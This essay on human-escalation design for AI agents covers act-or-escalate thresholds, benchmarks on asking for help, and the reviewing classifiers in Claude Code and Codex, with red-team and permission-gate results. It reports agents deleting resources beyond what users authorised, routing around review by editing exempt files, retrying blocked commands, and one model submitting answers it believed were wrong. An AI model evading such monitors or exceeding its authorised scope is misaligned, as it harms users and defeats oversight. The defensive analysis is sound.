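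Turan also shows the effect of combining a wide band with poor risk estimates. The test penalized allowing an action that the check should have blocked 50 times as heavily as a needless escalation. A language model scored the risk of each ambiguous action from 0 to 100, and the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. The threshold that let no dangerous action through also stopped practically every safe one. Turan had filled the set with hard and disguised cases, so results on ordinary work would be better. Still, lowering a threshold can't make up for a score that fails to separate safe actions from dangerous ones.

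It helps to settle clear cases without scoring them. *CARE* (2026), a check on shell commands, uses fixed rules for clear cases and sends only ambiguous commands to a language model, which denies them if it is unsure. CARE's final verdict is always allow or deny, so the model decides the ambiguous cases that would otherwise go to a human reviewer.

### The thresholds that models use by themselves

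An agent also chooses whether to ask before it acts. If it chose well, a designer could rely on its judgement instead of estimating *p* separately. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight language models make this choice.

Their rule restates the lower threshold in terms of the probability of being right. A model should act if that probability is at least 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. They prove that only this threshold minimizes the expected cost, provided that the model's estimate of its own accuracy is correct. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost. In this example, a model that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points would act whenever its true probability of being right is at least 65%.

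The models predicted four kinds of recorded decision: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint about how well a simple statistical rule predicted cases of that kind, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

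Because the hint stated the accuracy, the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a line and took the accuracy at which it reached 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right.

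Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, 38 points higher than that of the larger model in its family, while the small Qwen3.5 model's was 56% and the large one's was 81%. A company that upgraded its agent to a newer model from the same developer could get a very different number of escalations without changing any rules.

The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model was overconfident. The inference assumes that models use their own estimates as they use a stated hint, which may not be quite true. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy (80%) was close to its actual accuracy (78%), but the average hid estimates for individual conditions that ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too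 high.

Overconfidence and a low threshold are also separate faults. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-confidence, at 97%, yet it was among the models that escalated most readily. Correcting one fault can therefore leave the other in place or expose it.

Explaining the penalties for errors and escalations to the models helped, mostly when they could also reason at length. The table gives the share of cases in which two of the models made the choice with the lower penalty when an error was penalized four times as heavily as an escalation.

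| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

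Without the hint, the trained model's score fell from 100% to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. When errors were weighted four times as heavily as escalations, it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training is useful because it taught the model to use a known error rate, but a designer would still need to measure that rate and supply it.

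The refund agent would also need far finer estimates of how likely it is to be right. Its costs differ by a factor of 500, so it should act alone only if that likelihood is at least 99.8%. The largest cost ratio in the training was 50.

### Noticing a problem and handing it over

The choice was explicit in these experiments, but during longer work an agent first has to notice that information is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts in each task, 1,131 in total. One task is to count the "quick pit stops", but it doesn't specify how quick they have to be.

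The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model that has the missing facts and reveals each one only if asked for it specifically. The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that were relevant and the share of missing facts that the agent asked about. Irrelevant questions lower the score, so an agent that finds four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

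The four models in the main test solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts from the start. When they had to ask for the missing facts, they solved 4% to 24%. The GPT models rarely asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many questions about the databases, but they were often vague. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

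Agents have improved a great deal since. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with about 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. Changes in the test may explain some of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38%, up from 24% in the paper. But GPT-5.4 still scores close to 9%, and the newest models are far ahead of both.

Training can account for some such progress. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each relevant question, penalized it for irrelevant or repeated ones, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases alone also improved its questions about programming, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask.

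The software around the model matters too. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), tuned instructions about asking raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Telling Codex that it must ask worked well, while Claude Code responded more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. A result for one model in one program is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

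In all these tasks, someone can supply the missing fact, but a medical agent may need to hand a case over even when it has every fact. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 400 short episodes from 40 invented scenarios. Some episodes were complete, while others had a missing fact, an outdated summary, a contradiction or a warning sign that arrived after the request. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a human, and a missed escalation counted five times as much as a needless one.

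The best of the five models chose an acceptable action in 97% of the complete episodes. But even when instructed to look for gaps, contradictions and warning signs, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. One model was asked to refill a thyroid prescription and received information late in the episode that the patient had palpitations, tremor and weight loss. It identified these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but asked for clarification instead of escalating. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly failed to act on a problem it had identified in the programming tasks.

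One model, Gemma-3-4B, did worse with the instructions. It missed 48% of required escalations, up from 36%, because it began asking for clarification in cases it had previously escalated.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence could be used to trigger escalation. Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The best confidence threshold they found did not change any decisions.

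A controller that combined confidence with text searches for contradictions, missing facts and danger signs did much better. It cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, while escalating 7% to 17% of the episodes that did not require it. The text searches did just as well or better without the confidence score. However, they matched all 30 phrases in a test list but none of the 30 paraphrases, so they caught "shortness of breath" and missed "dyspnea". One search also wrongly detected a numb arm in the text "pharmacy, lot number", because "pharmacy" contains "arm" and "number" contains "numb".

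A single author decided the right action for each episode, without a clinician's review. The largest model had under ten billion parameters, so the miss rates are weak evidence about today's best models. The comparison between confidence and text searches is more useful because both used the same models and episodes, but the researchers knew the scenarios when they wrote the search terms.

### Whether an agent's confidence should trigger escalation

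Shaikh's system estimates how likely a small model's answer is to be correct while the model is still writing it. It bases the estimate on the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, rather than on the model's own report of how sure it is, which may be the wrong way to measure confidence. If the estimate falls too low, a larger model takes over. Shaikh calls this Bayesian self-escalation because the system updates its estimate as evidence arrives.

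At the last step, the small model should hand over to the larger one if its own chance of success is below a threshold. The threshold is the larger model's success rate minus the ratio of the penalty for handing over to the penalty for an error. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for handing over is 15% of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.75. With a perfect larger model, it would be 0.85. As in the weak-reviewer result, escalating makes sense less often when the reviewer is less able.

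Shaikh tried a simplified version with a fixed threshold on 257 programming problems. The small model solved 62.3% of them alone and the larger one 80.9%. With self-escalation, the pair solved 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the problems, on average after writing 29% of its answer. The pair generated slightly fewer words and symbols in total than the small model did alone, but this makes the method look more efficient than it is, because the larger model uses more computation to generate each word or symbol.

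The estimate of success was informative but far from reliable. Given one problem that the small model solved and one that it failed, the final estimate was higher for the solved problem about 76% of the time. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 problems that the small one failed. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, is less useful than its average success rate suggests if it finds the same cases hard.

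The most serious failures are confident mistakes. Shaikh proves that, at the right threshold, the extra loss from acting on faulty estimates is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failures look like successes, so no threshold on the same signal could catch them. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, although just as many cases needed escalation.

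There is still a good case for taking an agent's doubts into account, since the agent may notice contradictions that no rule covers. The signal is easy to collect, and the gains on HiL-Bench show that newer models are much better at asking. An agent that says it is unsure also usually gives the reviewer a place to start.

The case against using confidence is that it doesn't measure whether an action should be allowed. An agent may be rightly certain that it can complete a refund even though the refund is fraudulent or beyond its authority. A message that hijacks the agent can leave it as confident as before. And because the errors differ so much between models, a threshold tuned for one model may be useless after an upgrade.

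These objections are much stronger against letting an agent's confidence cancel an escalation than against letting its doubt cause one. The retailer can therefore let doubt turn an allow into an escalate, but never let confidence turn an escalate into an allow. This fits the rule that the strictest verdict wins, with the agent's doubt as one more escalation rule. If the agent is overconfident, the written rules return the same verdict they would have returned without the signal.

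An underconfident agent would cost money because the manager would spend time reviewing routine refunds. The lower threshold sets how much of this to tolerate. For a 40-dollar refund and a two-dollar review, *L*/*H* is 0.05, so even with a perfect reviewer, the trigger pays for itself only if at least one in twenty of the refunds the agent doubts is false.

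## Putting a model between the agent and the person

The refund agent's manager might review 40 cases a day. According to Anthropic, a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands by hand may face hundreds of decisions a day, most of them about routine work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed most of this reviewing to a second model, Anthropic with *auto mode* in Claude Code and OpenAI with *Auto-review* in its coding agent, Codex.

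Both reviewing models can allow or deny an action, but neither can refer it to a person. The user usually hears from the system because the model has denied several actions, not because one action was ambiguous.

A developer might ask an agent to clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies may exist both on the developer's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The request doesn't specify which copies the agent may delete, or whether it includes colleagues' branches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, online by early April 2026, mentions an incident in which Claude misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a server.

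### The path of an action in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code handled each action as of late November 2026:

1. Claude Code applies the written rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule puts it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the review.
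2. Actions that only read information run without review, and so do edits to files in the project folder. Some files are protected, including those that configure the agent itself, and changes to them still need review.
3. Almost everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.
4. If the classifier allows the action, it runs. If the classifier denies it, Claude receives a reason and carries on with the task.

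The agent can therefore list the branches freely, but to delete them it needs a shell command, which the classifier reviews.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking. Actions that pass run immediately. If an action fails, the classifier judges it again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict replaces the first. Anthropic ran the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the spring and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

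The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to give a wrong verdict, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's text. In the example, it can read the names of the branches the agent wants to delete, but not the listing that shows who created them. Claude Code supplies a few facts that the classifier would otherwise lack. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

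After a denial, Claude is instructed to look for a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block. The user is notified and can later approve the action from a list, which lets Claude try it again. The user can also clear many blocks in conversation, but only by being specific. For example, permission to *force-push* (overwrite a branch's history on the server) counts only if the user names the branch. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user's permission has no effect on a "hard" denial, such as the one for sending secrets outside the company. The user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

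### The path of an action in Codex

Codex starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the computer rather than by a model. In the usual setting, the agent can read files, change files in certain folders and run local commands, but it can't reach the network. Everything the sandbox permits runs without review. Deleting branches from a server requires the network, so the agent has to request approval.

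OpenAI documents that, by default, that request goes to the user. If the user has switched on Auto-review, it goes to a separate Codex agent that only decides whether the action may run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the other requests this agent handles, including edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Switching on Auto-review changes who reviews a request but doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

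The sandbox boundary therefore escalates an action, but only to a model, which can't pass a hard case up to the user.

The reviewing agent receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only lookups, so it could find out who created a branch, though it seldom runs them.

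If the reviewing agent denies the request, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the main agent. The main agent must not seek the same outcome by a workaround, but it may continue with a "materially safer" alternative or stop and ask the user. After a single denial, then, the main agent, rather than the reviewer, decides whether to involve a person. If the reviewer times out, Codex reports that separately and tells the main agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

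After a denial, the user can approve one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewing agent receives that approval but judges the action again, and it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI (2026) described its own use of this arrangement in May. Administrators set limits that employees can't change, common harmless commands run without approval, and the company's network policy requires approval for unfamiliar websites. Codex can also export a log of the approval decisions, which OpenAI's security team uses when another system reports something unusual.

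### Denial limits

A *denial limit* is a count of refused actions after which the system stops the agent and brings in a person. The two products set theirs as follows:

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If a user is present | Auto mode pauses and asks the user; approving the action resumes it | Codex warns the user and stops the agent's current turn |
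| If nobody is present | The action stays blocked and the agent keeps working | The turn still stops, so the task waits for the user |

Codex counts only the reviews in the current turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user.

Anthropic designed its limit for an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. The limit does little to stop a single bad action, and three chances may be enough for a persistent agent. In Anthropic's spring tests, the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts aren't independent, because the same command will often get the same verdict, and an agent that has read the reason for a denial may disguise its next command better.

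Claude Code's limit is now weaker when no person is present. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run when it reached the limit, but by November it left the action blocked and let the agent continue. Three mistaken denials no longer end an overnight job, but a misbehaving agent can keep trying. Again assuming that attempts are independent, at least one of ten would succeed 84% of the time. Developers can connect a program that receives the approval requests. Unattended runs now use auto mode only if someone selects it.

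The way a system counts denials also affects whether an agent reaches the limit. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. If the reviewer denied every sixth request, the agent would get at most nine denials in any 50 reviews and never reach the limit. The same agent would reach Claude Code's limit on total denials in a session after 120 reviews.

Mistaken denials rarely reach the limits by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic also measured in the spring, an agent doing harmless work would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to collect 20 denials. If it collects them sooner, that is usually because the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. The person who answers the prompt should supply that fact, since approving one action doesn't fix the cause.

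### Compared with escalating directly

The denial-based design saves users a lot of work, according to OpenAI's figures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI on April 30. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

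With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. If Codex had sent the seven denied actions straight to the user, there would have been seven interruptions instead of three. Nearly all of the reduction in interruptions therefore comes from letting a model approve routine requests, and very little from denying the rest instead of escalating them. The proportions will differ with other tasks and sandbox settings, and a reviewer that could escalate might also have sent the user some of the 713 actions it approved.

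Denying an action does save time when the user is away. An agent waiting for an answer may sit idle all night, whereas one that is denied can try something else within seconds. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

The loss is greatest when a person could easily have settled the question. The developer, for example, knows at once whether "old branches" includes those on the server. Without an escalate verdict, the model has to guess. If it allows the deletion, a colleague may lose work, and if it denies it, the agent may leave half the job undone without anyone having considered whether that was right.

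The design would work badly for the refund agent. Suppose a reviewing model denied the 4,000-dollar refund for the table and told the agent to find a safer alternative. The agent might offer the customer 900 dollars, which the retailer's rules allow. Approval of that offer would reset a count of consecutive denials, and the manager might never hear about a customer who was owed 4,000 dollars.

Claude Code does escalate some actions directly. By default, a command to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, skips the classifier. In a terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which Anthropic added after mid-July 2026. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends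 a new message. A direct escalation therefore doesn't have to stall an unattended agent, as long as the action is denied when nobody answers.

Developers can also escalate actions directly with ask rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a rule for "git push", the command that sends changes to a server. The rule matches only commands that begin with those words, so it misses the same command with an option inserted after "git". The guide recommends using a hook when a checkpoint has to inspect the whole command.

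### The companies' own tests

Anthropic published these results in the spring:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions are the most realistic test of harm, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. With only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

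The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also releases about a tenth of the overeager actions that the first stage would have stopped. Anthropic could instead send every disagreement between the stages to a person, which would add about 810 prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, those prompts would include roughly one harmful action that the second stage would have released. A user answering that many prompts would probably miss it, as most of Anthropic's paid testers missed a dangerous command.

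A narrower escalation looks more promising. A classifier could escalate when an action is dangerous and the only evidence of the user's consent is indirect. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes, as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The user can say in seconds whether they agreed.

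Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a March 2026 sample, all of which users had approved themselves. This suggests a low false-alarm rate, but the evidence is weaker if users approved requests without reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many do so by reflex.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as weakening a security setting without being asked, and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but it was tested on real actions, so the difference doesn't show that auto-review is safer. Auto-review also caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks in which planted text tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload files. The rate was 90.2% when attempts to delete or tamper with data were included, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.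 These rates may no longer hold, because the reviewing agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time and Codex was using GPT-5.6 Luna by November.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so some of the difference may not be due to the reviewer.

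### Tests by outside firms

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a project is public. Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fix the specific failures it had been shown. Because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, the 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode misses harmful actions in ordinary use.

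Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the July 2026 versions of both products against planted instructions. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

Most of that difference comes from the agents rather than the reviewers. Without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex result is more informative about reviewing. Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

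The test used a common browser connection, without either company's browser safeguards. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the zero. Outside researchers have since reported successful attacks on auto mode in small samples, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

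### When the request leaves the limits open

The branch example involves no attacker, only an unclear request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests in April. The tasks were to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. The researchers varied how precisely each request named its target, how many things it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For every request, they had a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

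Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the list. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. A model judged which actions went beyond the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

Two faults contributed to this figure. In 51 cases, the classifier never reviewed the action because the agent had edited a file in the project folder. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing stored files, it opened the file that listed them and deleted the entries. Anthropic exempts such edits from review because programmers can inspect and reverse them later, but that reasoning fails if the file controls a live system. Designers should check what the files in a folder control before exempting it.

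The classifier did review the other 91 out-of-bounds actions, and it allowed 64 of them (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed (32%). On tasks with more at stake, it blocked more actions of both kinds. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of denying them, which amounts to a direct escalate verdict. Overall, auto mode made little difference. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks.

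These rates come from a test designed to be ambiguous, so they don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The misses also may not all have been mistakes. Ji and colleagues hold that the correct answers follow mechanically from the wording of each request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November with newer products and looked for the information that each correct answer required. For 132 of 143 out-of-bounds actions by three agents, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands. For example, a request might ask an agent to delete old files without mentioning that only the user's own files counted.

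In this newer test, Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%) and Auto-review missed 78 of 84 (93%). These rates don't fairly compare the two reviewers, because each judged actions proposed by its own agent. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier twice more, it missed 10 and then 16, so an agent can sometimes succeed by repeating a command unchanged.

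More capable reviewing models didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of the 84 Codex actions, while the standard model missed 77. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of the 24 Claude Code actions, but it did so by refusing to answer every time it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a denial. False alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

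Stating the limits helped far more. The researchers added a sentence to each request that named, for instance, the owner and the part of the system the agent could touch. They then had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again:

| | Misses without the sentence | Misses with it | False alarms without it | False alarms with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

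The reviewer still needs enough information to check the command against the limits. A command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job. With the limits stated, a set of models using one common procedure missed 60% of out-of-bounds job cancellations when they couldn't read the results of earlier commands, and 4% when they could. Withholding those results protects Claude Code's classifier from text planted in them, but it also makes violations like these harder to catch.

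Yang and colleagues' records from Codex also show where a direct escalate verdict would and wouldn't help. The reviewing agent rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky it is. With the limits stated, the agent rated 30 of the 84 out-of-bounds actions low for authorization and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them and denied 14. For nearly all of the 16, it noted that the action was small or reversible. The agent had already rated authorization low, so these cases should have gone to the user.

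Without the limits, however, the model rated 74 of the 84 as properly authorized. A third verdict wouldn't have caught those, because the model showed no uncertainty that would trigger it. The agents almost never went out of bounds when the request named its target, but when it gave only a range of tickets and omitted the word "my", 31% to 75% of requests led to an out-of-bounds proposal, depending on the agent. A designer could therefore write a rule to escalate any deletion of something the user hasn't named, so that escalation doesn't depend on the model detecting a gap.

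The user would best answer such an escalation by stating the limits, not just by saying yes or no to one command. When Yang and colleagues ran all 128 tasks again with the extra sentence stating the limits, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-bounds action. The researchers had taken those sentences from the answer key, and a real user will sometimes forget to mention a limit. But asking before the first deletion would interrupt the developer only once, and the answer would guide both the agent and its reviewer for the rest of the task.

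## Holding the action, resuming it and recording the decision

A developer at a keyboard can answer an agent's question within seconds, but a support manager may have gone home for the weekend. If the refund agent proposes the 4,000-dollar refund on a Friday evening, the software may have to hold the request until Monday. It then has to pay exactly what the manager approved, unless something has since made the payment wrong.

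An escalated action goes through seven states:

| State | What the system stores | What can go wrong without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The exact tool call, the rules it matched and the facts the check read | Nobody can prove that the refund the company paid is the one the manager approved |
| Held | The pending request and the point where the work should resume | A restart loses the request, or the refund runs during the review |
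| Assigned | The reviewer's role, the time of the notice and the deadline | The request sits in a shared inbox |
| Decided or timed out | The decision, the person who made it and the reason, or the fact that the deadline passed | The software treats silence as a yes, or the customer hears that the company rejected the claim when nobody read it |
| Rechecked | The current facts and the result of the comparison | The company acts on an approval that no longer fits the case |
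| Run | The used-up permission and a unique key for the payment | A retry pays the customer twice |
| Effect recorded | The payment company's confirmation | The retailer can't tell whether the customer has the money |

The sample code in Microsoft's tutorial covers the states from "proposed" to "decided". Once the manager approves, the agent may proceed without another check of the facts. That is reasonable after a five-minute wait, but much less so after a weekend, when the facts have had more time to change.

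### Keeping the request while the agent waits

The simplest way to hold an action is to leave the agent's program running until an answer comes, but long waits make this fragile. On Amazon's platform for running agents, a program loses its session after 15 minutes if waiting stops it from answering status checks. Microsoft's sample code keeps pending requests in working memory, which a restart would erase, and Microsoft tells developers to use something like a database in production.

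AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a sturdier method. The workflow creates a *task token*, which identifies this pause, and then stops. A separate approval application shows the request to the manager and returns the token with the manager's answer, and the workflow resumes where it stopped. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so the manager doesn't need them. The agent shouldn't have them, or it could approve its own request.

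AWS also advises developers to store the whole case file before they notify the reviewer, because the file is usually too large for an email. The file should include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds what the agent has done so far.

The file should include the original facts as well as the agent's account of them. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million. Software finds three departures from the insurer's guidelines. The agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy. A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves the policy.

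The approval was faulty because the reviewer never saw the three exceptions and was a junior underwriter, when the insurer's rules require a senior one for a property of that value. The software accepted it because the reviewer had access to the approval tool. In the design that Bhadane and colleagues propose, the system keeps the three exceptions as facts and stores the summary separately, as the agent's assertion. It also checks that the reviewer has authority over the particular case, not just access to the tool. The retailer should likewise show its manager the photographs themselves and confirm that whoever clicked "approve" is a support manager.

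Some actions need more than one reviewer. Microsoft's software can require a set number of approvals from a larger group, such as two out of five. But the 3,000-dollar refund by bank transfer needs approval from both a support manager and the fraud team, and a two-out-of-five rule could accept two support managers, neither of whom had checked the account.

### When nobody answers

Denying the action is the usual default when nobody answers, and it suits actions that an agent can easily propose again. Microsoft's 300-second limit would not suit the refund, because an honest customer who complained on a Friday evening would be refused before anyone reviewed the claim. If the retailer does deny unanswered requests, it should at least record them as timeouts, as Codex does, and tell the customer that nobody has reviewed the claim yet.

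Another default is to pass the request to a second reviewer. AWS suggests this, along with escalating to management or falling back to a safe outcome, which typically means blocking the action. If two managers each miss one deadline in ten, and their absences are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. The benefit is smaller when they are absent for the same reason, as they probably are on a Friday evening. The second reviewer also needs as much authority as the first, or a slow reply becomes a way to get an easier decision. The designer still has to choose a final default, because the second reviewer may not answer either.

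The agent can also continue with other work while the action is on hold. AWS's platform supports this by running the approval in the background. The refund agent could help other customers all weekend, but it could cause an overpayment if it kept working on the same complaint. For example, it might offer the owner of the cracked table a partial refund of 900 dollars, which the rules let it pay at once. If the manager then approved the original request, the retailer would pay 4,900 dollars for a 4,000-dollar table. Running the rules again before the second payment would catch this, because the overpayment rule would now match. It would be simpler to block all other refunds on an order while one is pending.

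For the table, the retailer could combine all three. The agent moves on to other customers, the request goes to a second manager if the first hasn't answered by 11 a.m. on Monday, and the system denies it if nobody has answered by Tuesday evening.

Using the same default for every escalated action would be a mistake, because some actions are meant to prevent harm. If an agent sees signs of theft and asks to freeze a customer's account, denying the request after a timeout leaves the thief with access. A temporary freeze that lapses unless a person confirms it may be a better default. The rule that escalates an action is a good place to set its deadline and default.

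### Approvals that no longer fit the facts

Bhadane and colleagues' main example is an insurer's AI agent that may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review. It approves a claim for 4,800 dollars. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, which requires senior approval. The agent's approval was valid when given, but the insurer should no longer rely on it to pay the claim.

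They deal with this by separating an *approval* from an *allowance*. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorized agent, and it stays in the record whatever happens later. An allowance is the system's permission to carry out the action now, and it lasts only while the facts behind the approval stay the same.

For the payout, the sequence is as follows:

1. The system records the approval along with everything the decision depended on. This includes the 4,800-dollar estimate, the 5,000-dollar limit, the version of the rules, the approver's authority and the evidence. Bhadane and colleagues call this list the *decision read set*.
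2. The system issues an allowance for the payment.
3. The revised estimate arrives and goes into the log. The amount is in the read set, so the system marks the earlier decision as stale and judges the payment again.
4. The new amount requires senior review, so the system holds the payment and escalates it.
5. When the senior reviewer approves, the system checks all the requirements again before it issues a new allowance.
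6. Immediately before paying, the software that makes the payment asks whether the allowance is still current.

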